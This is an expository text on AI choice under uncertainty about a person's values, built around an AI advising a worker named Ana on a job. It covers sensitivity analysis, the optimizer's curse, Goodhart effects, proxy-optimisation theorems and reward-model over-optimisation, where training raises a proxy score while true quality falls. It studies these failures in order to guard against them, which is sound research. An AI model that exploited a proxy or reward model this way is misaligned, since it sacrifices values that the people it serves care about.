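The promotion becomes the better choice when p exceeds 4.8 / 8.8, or about 0.545. The AI puts p at 0.5. One observation more than 1.2 times as probable under candidate 1 as under the other two would reverse the advice. So would moving four percentage points of probability from candidate 2 to candidate 1. Observing her overtime does not change the ratio between these two candidates, so those four points depend on the AI's initial assumptions.

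The AI should also vary the scale of each candidate and try leaving each one out.

| What changes | When the present job keeps the highest average |
|---|---|
| Probability of candidate 1 | Between 0.21 and 0.545 |
| Candidate 1's scores, multiplied by a factor | Between 0.27 and 1.2 |
| Candidate 2's scores, multiplied by a factor | Between 0.78 and 2.8 |
| Candidate 3's scores, multiplied by a factor | Above 0.33 |
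| Leaving out candidate 1 | Never: part-time work wins, 8.0 to 6.4 |
| Leaving out candidate 2 | Never: the promotion wins, 8.3 to 6.3 |
| Leaving out candidate 3 | Never: the promotion wins, 6.25 to 6.0 |

The factor of 1.2 appears twice because an average depends only on each probability multiplied by its scores, so overstating the odds of candidate 1 by 20 per cent has the same effect on the ranking as overstating its scores by 20 per cent. Testing the two separately can make the choice look safer than it is, because a 10 per cent error in each, in the same direction, would be enough to change the choice.

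The AI should then report the margin and the possible loss along with its recommendation. The present job leads by 0.4 points out of 10. If it is the wrong choice, Ana loses at most 4 points under any candidate utility function, while she could lose 10 with either of the other jobs.

### A fragile ranking with a bounded loss

These figures show that the recommendation is easy to overturn but not very dangerous to follow. A ranking is stable if the same action stays on top across all the probabilities and scales that are still plausible. An outcome is acceptable if the chosen action does well enough under every candidate that is still plausible, even if another action would have done better. The present job's top ranking is not stable, but its outcome is acceptable if a score of 6 is good enough.

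A choice can also pass the first test and fail the second. If candidate 1 had a probability of 0.9, the promotion would score 9.2 and the present job 6.0, and a modest error in the probabilities or scales would not reverse the ranking. But there would still be a 6 per cent chance that candidate 2 was right and that the AI had picked the worst possible job for Ana. A designer who checked only whether the ranking was stable would miss this. That level of risk would not matter when choosing lunch, but it might be unacceptable when deciding on an operation.

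When the ranking is fragile, a choice can matter even if the averages are close. The promotion and the present job have nearly equal averages, but their scores differ by 4 points under candidate 1 and by 6 under candidate 2. The better option depends on which candidate is right, so the AI has a reason to ask Ana before deciding. If it has to act without asking, the limit on the loss is a better argument for the present job than its 0.4 lead in the average.

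That limit is only as accurate as the scores. Under candidate 1, Ana would lose four points out of 10 by turning down the promotion. That may understate her loss if the higher income would pay for her mother's care.

### Do worst-case rules paralyse?

Critics often complain that worst-case rules stop an AI from doing anything useful. Brown and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway and a robot that will not cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. The complaint is fair for some versions of the rule. Mindermann and Armstrong's result about regret shows the extreme case, in which every possible reward function is a candidate. Each course of action is then terrible under some reward function, so the rule gives no useful guidance.

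But a cautious rule can favor acting. In the factory, doing nothing was the risky option, and the most cautious policy replaced the most parts. For the car that never merges, the worst case is that its passenger misses an urgent hospital appointment. If a rule ignores this, the designer has scored the outcomes wrongly by treating inaction as harmless. For Ana, the worst-case rule clearly picks one action, the same one that expected utility picks. Paralysis is most likely when the list of candidates is so broad that every action, including waiting, looks equally bad.

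A second complaint is that the worst-case rule's choice depends on which candidates the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds a fourth candidate, in which Ana secretly finds her present job unbearable, with a score of −100 for that job and 5 for each of the other two jobs. The rule then rejects her present job, however improbable this candidate is.

Under expected utility, the choice also switches away from the present job once the fourth candidate's probability exceeds about 0.4 per cent. Under CVaR over the worst tenth, it switches at about 0.6 per cent. Both rules therefore depend on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a few tenths of a per cent. Their advantage over the worst-case rule is that a candidate with negligible probability has a negligible effect.

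The worst-case rule does better when a candidate is removed. It still picks the present job whichever of the original three is removed, whereas expected utility changes its choice every time. Minimax regret keeps the present job only when candidate 3 is removed. So the complaint holds for extra candidates with extreme scores, but in Ana's case expected utility depends more than the worst-case rule does on which ordinary candidates are on the list.

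A designer can limit the problem by admitting only candidates above some minimum probability, or by using CVaR, which needs no such cut-off. Each method has a setting that affects the answer (the minimum probability, the size of the tail, or λ). Someone who tries several settings and keeps the one whose result they like best has replaced Ana's preference with their own, so it is safer to fix the settings before calculating which job comes out best.

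## Checking for values that the candidates leave out

Every rule for choosing Ana's job uses the scores that her candidates give each job. If those scores contain errors, an AI that picks the highest-scoring job will tend to pick one whose score is too high. And if all the candidates omit something Ana cares about, even a very cautious rule will ignore it.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

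Choosing the option with the highest estimated value favors both good options and overestimated ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

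The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better, but only slowly. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are one point apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

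The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose an AI estimates the value of 1,000 plans for Ana. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. If the values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan that looks best has an estimated value of about 4.6. Because values and errors have the same spread, on average half of that estimate is error, and the plan is worth only about 2.3.

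Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule. With a mean of 0, the correction is:

expected true value = estimate × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the true values and σₑ is that of the errors. In the example the formula halves every estimate, so the AI correctly expects 2.3 from the top plan. It still picks that plan, because halving all the estimates leaves their order unchanged.

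The correction fails if the prior is wrong. An AI that believes its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies the estimate by 0.8 and expects 3.7. A post on a statistics blog, also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), describes the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn from the whole set of estimates how widely the true values vary. But the spread of the estimates depends only on the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. A total of 2 could come from variances of 1 and 1, or from 1.75 for the values and 0.25 for the errors. An AI that believed the second pair would expect 4.0 from a plan worth 2.3. It would need repeated estimates of the same plans, or the results of past choices, to find out which pair is right.

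A wrong prior can also lead the AI to choose the wrong plan. Suppose the AI has misunderstood something basic about ten of the 1,000 plans, so that its errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan is now almost always one of those ten. It scores about 15 and is worth about 0.2. An AI that knew it had misunderstood one plan in a hundred this way, but not which ones, would expect a plan that scored 4 to be worth 1.9 and a plan that scored 6 to be worth only 0.3, so it would avoid the highest scores.

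*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the shape of the distributions matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the draws above four standard deviations are also above five. So when value and error are both normal, a very high total most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error. If huge errors are less rare than huge values, the highest totals consist almost entirely of error.

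### A value that no candidate mentions

Bayes' rule can correct a plan's score only for things the AI has considered. The three candidates for Ana's utility function include only income and free time, and differ in how much weight they give each. Suppose Ana also cares a great deal about being treated with respect, her present manager humiliates her, and either of the other jobs would move her to another team. The AI's records contain only her hours and pay, so none of the candidates accounts for respect. A fourth candidate that did might score the promotion at 5, the present job at −20 and part-time work at 8.

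If the AI gives this candidate a probability of q and reduces the other three in proportion, the averages become:

- promotion: 5.8 − 0.8q
- present job: 6.2 − 26.2q
- part-time: 4 + 4q

The present job ranks below the promotion once q exceeds 0.4 / 25.4, or about 1.6 per cent. Leaving the candidate out sets q to 0, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0. If the AI had started q at 0.1 per cent, a single observation 20 times as probable under this candidate as under the others, such as Ana crying after a meeting, would have raised q to about 2 per cent and changed the advice.

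Cautious rules cannot account for a candidate that is missing from the list. Using the original list, the AI tells Ana that she can lose at most 4 points by staying in her job, but that maximum rises to 28 when the fourth candidate is included.

The choice of a common scale can also hide the danger. With range normalisation, the −20 counts as no worse than a score of 0 under the other candidates. The probability needed to overturn the present job then rises from 1.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, so an AI that includes the right value can still ignore it in practice.

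### What happens to the things a proxy ignores

Ana's AI is choosing between three jobs, and the present job may or may not come with a bad manager. An AI that could keep adjusting every part of her life would cause more systematic damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that improves the world as measured by a proxy. A person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person. Each attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level.

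Their first theorem states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy's score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

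Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being start at 6, true utility starts at 16. The system maximises only revenue and engagement. If it lowers diversity and well-being equally to do so, true utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

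Averaging the candidates does not avoid this problem. Ana's three candidates include only income and free time, so any average of them does too. An AI that made thousands of small decisions to maximise the average would have the same reason to sacrifice her friendships and health as an AI that followed the best guess.

The theorem doesn't by itself show that the person ends up worse off, because a proxy might ignore things that matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. For any chosen level of true utility, the states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the attributes' minimums. Roughly, nobody can keep raising or lowering an attribute forever without running out of resources or falling below the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing every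 incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

### When neglect makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0.

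Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. If both features start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The proof shows only that the proxy would do harm if beauty could fall far enough, and here beauty cannot fall below 0. Neth finds the condition too weak in this respect.

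Neth also finds the compactness condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state scores below −100, the set of states scoring at least −100 includes every state the resources allow. That set extends downwards without end once one ignores the minimums, so it is not bounded and compactness fails. But giving Ana's utility function a lower limit would not make it safe to ignore her health. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps utility between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although the order of the states is the same and the happiness proxy still leads to the same poor state.

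Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum. An AI that fully maximises the proxy then misses the best state.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. An AI that fully maximises the proxy then leaves the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

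Both conditions hold when happiness and beauty start at 3, but only Minimal Balance holds when they start at 2. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, so an AI could apply it to Ana without deciding how many points her friendships are worth.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best state and the one the proxy leads to, which is 2.4 in his example. Actual proxy loss compares that final state with the starting point. It is 1.75 from the better start and −0.25 from the worse one, which the proxy improved on. Finding and maximising the true utility function would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 points of utility.

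Actual Balance is plausible for Ana. If she lost every friend, it is hard to see how more money and more free evenings could leave her better off than she is now. The assumption about resources is the weaker part of the argument, because in the model every feature competes with the others. If more free time improves Ana's health, an AI that maximises her free time may protect her health without measuring it. In reply to a related point, Neth says that such correlations tend to fail when an AI strongly optimises a proxy, since the AI has a reason to find ways of raising the proxy without improving what the proxy leaves out. He also stresses that his results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins.

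### Does counting all the uncertainty remove the problem?

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues that an AI can avoid this kind of failure if it accounts properly for what its designers don't know. In his example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. If the designers penalise it only for running over a baby, it spares the baby but smashes vases. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, it might estimate that people value one object in six, each about a tenth as much as a baby. Each unknown object then counts, on average, as a sixtieth of a baby, so the robot takes a more careful route.

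People underestimate how much they have left out, and Armstrong wants the AI to allow for that as well. Suppose they first say that they value one in twelve unknown objects, then one in nine after the robot breaks too many, then one in six, when they actually value one in three. The robot can learn that their corrections are always too small and move to one in three itself. Armstrong concludes that if designers account for all their uncertainty, directly or through methods like this, no Goodhart problem remains.

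A commenter asked what would happen if the designers gave some terrible kind of computation a value of 0 with no uncertainty. The AI would have no evident way to find the mistake. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped. He had already accepted in the essay that people's uncertainty might include things nobody can yet imagine, which designers could not put into a model.

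Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart*, withdrawing a similar claim he had once made about the kind of Goodhart effect that the optimiser's curse produces. He starts from the intuition that an average of several slightly wrong utility functions is itself slightly wrong, so if maximising one such function is dangerous, maximising the average is too. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason why it should never fail.

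### Realizability and calibration

Demski's more precise objection is that Bayesian methods often need realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true, to guarantee good results. An AI is a small part of the world it has to model, so it cannot list every possibility. Without realizability, its beliefs may keep swinging between wrong hypotheses as evidence arrives and never settle.

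The AI's estimates must also be calibrated, which means that nobody can improve them by moving all the estimates of a given size up or down. A Bayesian AI always expects its own estimates to be calibrated, but it may be wrong.

In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the AI knows how widely the true values vary but considers only two hypotheses about the standard deviation of its errors, 0.25 and 0.5, when it is actually 1. As results come in, the AI becomes almost certain of 0.5, the less wrong of the two. However many top plans it tries, it goes on expecting 3.7 from plans that turn out to be worth 2.3. If it instead used a simple rule that compared past estimates with results, it would notice the pattern and halve the scores.

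Demski thinks calibrated learning therefore deals with the optimiser's curse better than Bayes' rule alone. But it can correct only the kinds of estimates that the AI has checked often. An AI that has checked hundreds of plans with scores up to 4 has learned little about a plan that scores 15, and a powerful optimiser searches for plans with such unusually high scores. Calibration is also harder for values than for the weather. To check a forecast of Ana's well-being, the AI needs to observe her well-being, but its measurements, such as her survey answers, may leave out the same things as its candidates.

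### A true value with a weight of 0.3

Suppose now that the true utility function is among the candidates and has a probability of 0.3. Demski argues that the AI could still sacrifice it completely. Say every candidate scores actions from 0 to 10. Action A scores 0 under the true function and 10 under the others, so its expected score is 7. Action B scores 10 under the true function and v under the others, so its expected score is 3 + 0.7v. If v is below about 5.7, the AI picks A, even though A is the worst possible action for the person.

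If the true function has a weight of 0.3, the AI will give up one point of true value for anything more than 0.43 points under every other candidate. The weight does not reserve 30 per cent of the AI's effort for the true function. Only a weight above one half rules out a score of 0 under the true function when a score of 10 is available, and even a weight of 0.6 guarantees only 3.3 points out of 10.

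The AI didn't sacrifice Ana's second candidate, which has a probability of 0.3, because her present job scores 6 under that candidate and does well under the others. A longer search could turn up a travelling sales job that scores 10, 0 and 9 under the three candidates. That job averages 6.8, which beats the present job's 6.2. If the AI chooses it and Ana really wants free time, she will be 6 points worse off than in her present job.

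Demski admits that his worst case ignores how much plausible candidates have in common. They must all fit the same evidence about Ana, so an action that is terrible under one will often be poor under others. One commenter used this to defend averaging. If the AI is unsure which of several measures of happiness is right, pursuing the real causes of happiness will probably raise most of them, while a trick such as flooding brains with endorphins raises only one.

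Demski replied with the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples. It will make an object that works as both only if that is efficient enough, just as Armstrong's robot chose the compromise square only because it scored higher on average. Otherwise the AI will make just one of the two and risk choosing the wrong one.

### Armstrong's answers

In the comments, Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability but said that his approach provides it. His procedure constructs the desired utility function, so the correct function is in the set by definition, as long as the set is large enough to contain whatever the procedure might produce. The AI doesn't have to foresee every future problem, because the procedure only needs to define something under which a new problem counts as a problem when the AI meets it.

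He also rejected the conclusion about weights below one half, because it assumes that true utility changes roughly in proportion to resources. If people's values are fragile, losing one important thing sharply lowers utility. If action A in the example scores −20 under the true function instead of 0, its average falls from 7 to 1. Action B averages at least 3, so the AI picks B. Armstrong's calculation with 1,005 possible values relied on the same idea, using a minimum that no surplus elsewhere could offset.

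Demski was not fully persuaded. He suspected designers would get a more robust procedure by assuming that the truth is not in the set, partly because a large enough set may be impractical and partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. But he said he had not fully absorbed the point about construction and might change his mind. He agreed that the argument about the weights needs further assumptions. He would rather base them on the agreement between candidates learned from the same data than on how utility responds to resources, though he did not think this would be quite enough.

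Armstrong's first answer secures realizability by defining the correct utility function as the one the procedure constructs. But if none of the procedure's questions bring up Ana's manager, that function will omit respect, and Ana would still be miserable. The doubt is now whether the procedure captures what matters to her, rather than whether the set contains the truth, and adding candidates cannot remove it.

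The answer about steep losses is stronger because it shows that information about the shape of people's values can protect a candidate with a low probability. But the AI has to know which losses are steep and preserve them. If it rescales the true function to run from 0 to 10, action A scores 0 again and the AI chooses it. If it doesn't rescale the function, an improbable candidate with an enormous loss can determine the decision, as the fourth candidate does in Ana's case with a probability of less than 2 per cent.

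Armstrong's main claim is probably true as he states it, because an AI that had accounted for everything would have nothing left to get wrong. But the claim is of little use to a designer, because nobody can tell when an AI has accounted for everything. Demski's objections apply to any list of candidates that someone could write down.

### Would a rough approximation still avoid disaster?

Armstrong falls back on the claim that even a rough approximation of the ideal function would avoid terrible outcomes. His example of such an outcome is an AI ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He reasons that if it is clear to us that most people would hate total loneliness, it will also be clear to a very intelligent AI, which will avoid that outcome.

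A reader objected in the comments on his research agenda that the argument relies on intelligence at the wrong stage. As the reader understood the proposal, a separate procedure constructs the utility function and designers then give it to the AI, whose intelligence can't improve a function that is already fixed. In Ana's case, the AI might correctly predict that she would be miserable under her current manager, but if the function gives no weight to respect, that prediction won't affect the AI's advice.

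Armstrong replied that he had meant a different arrangement, in which the AI has the ideal function as its goal and works out approximations for itself. Its knowledge of people then affects the choice, because evidence that Ana would be wretched is evidence about the score the ideal function would give. The reader agreed that this made sense if the ideal procedure is a good definition of human preferences. That left the questions of how to point an AI at the output of a procedure that nobody can run, and why anyone should trust the procedure. Armstrong sketched answers to both and said that they needed more research.

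The claim is much weaker if the AI has a fixed approximation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. The AI's utility function is exactly right about three of the four settings.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value in the AI's function |
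|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximises this function causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong state will pass some function like this. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so the test would have to detect a single error among them. The test can tolerate more errors if people regard many states as perfect. If 100,000 of the settings were perfect, a function would have to be wrong about nearly 10 per cent of all settings before maximising it could guarantee the worst outcome.

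The railway example proves that a function can match people's values almost everywhere, pass a test and still lead to the worst outcome. It doesn't show how often training would produce such functions, and designers would probably notice an error about a train crash.

The direction of the error matters too. If the AI had wrongly valued the straight setting at 0.1, it would have turned train 2 and lost only 0.2, whereas it lost 0.9 by overrating the crash. An approximation that misses some good outcomes can be fairly safe, but one that overrates a single terrible outcome may not be. Armstrong's claim is most plausible for an AI that treats unfamiliar outcomes as worse than they look.

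### Looking for omissions

Designers can start by checking the top-ranked option, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors. Testing the function on a random sample of a million switch settings would almost certainly miss the one crash, but checking the top-ranked setting would reveal it immediately. For a recommended job, designers should ask which features produced its high score and whether the AI's evidence includes anything comparable.

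The next check uses the theorem about neglected features. The designers list things in Ana's life now that no candidate includes, such as her friendships, her health and how people treat her. They then predict what the recommended plan would do to each. For anything predicted to fall sharply, they ask Neth's question of whether Ana would be worse off than she is today if she lost it entirely. If she would, the candidates need a new feature, even if nobody can yet give it a number.

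*Detect Goodhart and shut down* likens optimisers' extreme solutions to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but not new data, and suggests borrowing the remedies. A standard remedy is to hold back some data and test the result on it. To reveal an omitted value, the held-back data must be of a different kind from the rest. Holding back a fifth of Ana's overtime record would reveal nothing about her manager, because none of the record mentions him. A friend's description of how she talks about work might reveal the omission.

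Armstrong suggests that people fear over-optimised results because they implicitly know something important that the reward functions leave out. If Ana or a designer is uncomfortable with a plan that scores well under every candidate, the AI should also treat that discomfort as evidence of a missing value, even when nobody can explain it.

After the choice, the AI can compare its forecasts with what happened. It should include only the options it recommended, because those are the ones the optimiser's curse affects. Neth considers a simpler version, in which people stop the optimisation when things start getting worse and then try to build a better proxy. This doesn't require an exact measure of true utility, but people do have to recognise a decline. That can be difficult, because the harm may appear late, or Ana may be unhappy because her mother is ill and not because of the job. Zhuang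 and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy over time so that it always includes the features to which true utility is most and least sensitive. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all those sensitivities would hardly need a proxy.

None of these checks can show that the list is complete, so the designers should also work out how large an omission would have to be to change the advice. The present job leads the promotion by 0.4 points. If they allow a 5 per cent chance that something is missing, the advice changes when the missing value puts the present job more than 7.6 points below the promotion. With a lead of 3 points, the gap would have to exceed 57. The designers should therefore search longer for omissions when the lead is narrow, especially if Ana could not easily reverse the choice. If she can still move to another team after three months, a missed value may mean three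 bad months, but if the promotion will never come up again, the harm could be much greater.

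## Measuring uncertainty in trained reward models

Ana's AI has three candidates, so its designers can inspect each one. But the reward models used to train language models have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can list all the other parameter settings that would fit the same comparisons. Researchers therefore estimate the uncertainty indirectly, for example by training a reward model several times and seeing where the copies disagree. They have also tested whether using these estimates prevents Goodhart effects when a language model is trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

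### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. The new model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). Each training example contains a prompt, the answer that a rater preferred (y⁺) and the answer that the rater rejected (y⁻). Training adjusts the parameters to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

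loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the difference in scores, so the loss is small when the formula gives a high probability to the rater's choice. If two replies to Ana score 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores together almost three times as strongly.

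The 73 per cent is a prediction of how often raters would choose that reply, not a measure of how certain the model's scores are. A prediction of 50 per cent could mean that thousands of raters compared similar replies and split evenly, or that the training data contained nothing like these replies and their scores happen to be close.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Two reward models with identical preferences could therefore differ by 5 on every answer and appear to disagree strongly when researchers compare them. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, describes penalising scores for drifting from zero during training, a remedy that practitioners often overlook.

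### Disagreement among raters and ignorance in the model

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Suppose we have several versions of a reward model that all fit the comparisons, and each predicts a probability p that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B. The variance of the rater's choice then has two parts:

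total variance = variance of p across the versions + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p measures the model's uncertainty about p, and the average of p(1 − p) measures how evenly raters split. In each row below, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25.

| Predictions of the versions | Model's ignorance | Split among raters |
|---|---|---|
| All predict 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half predict 0.1, half predict 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
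| Half predict 0, half predict 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

More comparisons of A with B would be useless if all the versions predict 0.5, but would show which versions are right if half predict 0 and half predict 1.

The usual statistical model treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared reward. This fits poorly when half of the raters always prefer blunt advice and half always prefer gentle advice, because no individual rater is undecided. Even a reward model that has learned this split perfectly can't predict which kind of advice a particular person wants.

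### Where the estimates come from

The most common method is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and use the standard deviation of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so in some ensembles the members share one language model and each adds only a small network at the end. Another version saves compute by using a single network and switching off a random part of it on each run.

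A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Instead of one set of weights, the method computes an approximate normal distribution over the weights that fit the comparisons. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty of an answer's score is:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

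The sum runs over the training comparisons, and λ sets how tightly the weights cluster around zero before training. Suppose z contains just two numbers, for warmth and detail. The training data has 99 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of warmth but not in detail, and λ is 1. H is then 100 for warmth and 1 for detail, so one unit of warmth adds an uncertainty of 0.1 to a score and one unit of detail adds 1. H does not depend on the raters' verdicts, so this estimate would be just as small if they had contradicted each other on every comparison.

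A third kind of reward model outputs a variance along with each score, and learns to make it large where raters disagree. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models, that this variance reflects ambiguity in the human data, whereas a distribution over weights reflects the model's lack of knowledge. The variance is itself a network output, so it can be wrong for unfamiliar answers, just as the score can.

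| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Answers on which the data leave the score open and the members extrapolate differently | Errors that all the members make |
| Bayesian last layer | Answers whose features rarely varied in the comparisons | Anything that the features leave out |
| Predicted variance | Answers on which raters tend to split | Answers unlike the training data |

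None of the three would have revealed that the AI knew nothing about Ana's manager, unless the inputs contained some trace of him.

### What *RewardUQ* compared

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight sets of extra weights that adjust every layer, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network, and a Bayesian last layer. The training data came from three public collections of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The researchers started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork versions of Qwen 3 that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons to score answers. They evaluated the trained models on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

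For each answer, a method gives a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 with margins of 0.4 make a confident prediction, but with margins of 0.6 they do not. The ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

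Here w is the share of comparisons the model gets right, CT is the share it gets right with confidence, and CF is the share it gets wrong with confidence. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident about 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34.

The researchers also measured calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. For the intervals, they counted an error only when the actual frequency fell outside the predicted bounds. Very wide bounds pass this test easily, so it is informative only alongside a measure that rewards confidence.

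The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three collections. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when that model had already learned to score answers, and did worse than the other two methods when it had not. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an average error in the predicted probabilities mostly below 0.1, although the ensemble of small networks became unstable at 32 billion parameters.

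The result about starting models suggests that a designer will often gain more from better features than from a better way of computing uncertainty. Most earlier studies started from generic language models, so they may have underrated methods that keep the language model frozen. But *RewardUQ* does not go on to train a language model against the scores. Zhang and colleagues complain that benchmarks in the field generally have the same limitation, testing how accurate the uncertainty is but not how much it helps. A test set also contains only answers already collected, whereas training against a reward model produces new ones selected for their high scores.

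### Training against the score

Over-optimisation is a Goodhart effect in which training raises a reward model's score while the true quality of the answers falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

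They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, many small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

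best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Optimising to twice the best distance, which is four times the best KL divergence, therefore loses everything gained. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

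Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more, which surprised the researchers. Adding a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

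The ordinary optimiser's curse alone does not explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy's errors were independent of the gold score and both were normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's correction would apply, and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors violated these assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart effect were present.

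*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Such a law would be the most useful one for modelling a single person, because Ana will answer only a limited number of questions.

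### Low average error and large regret

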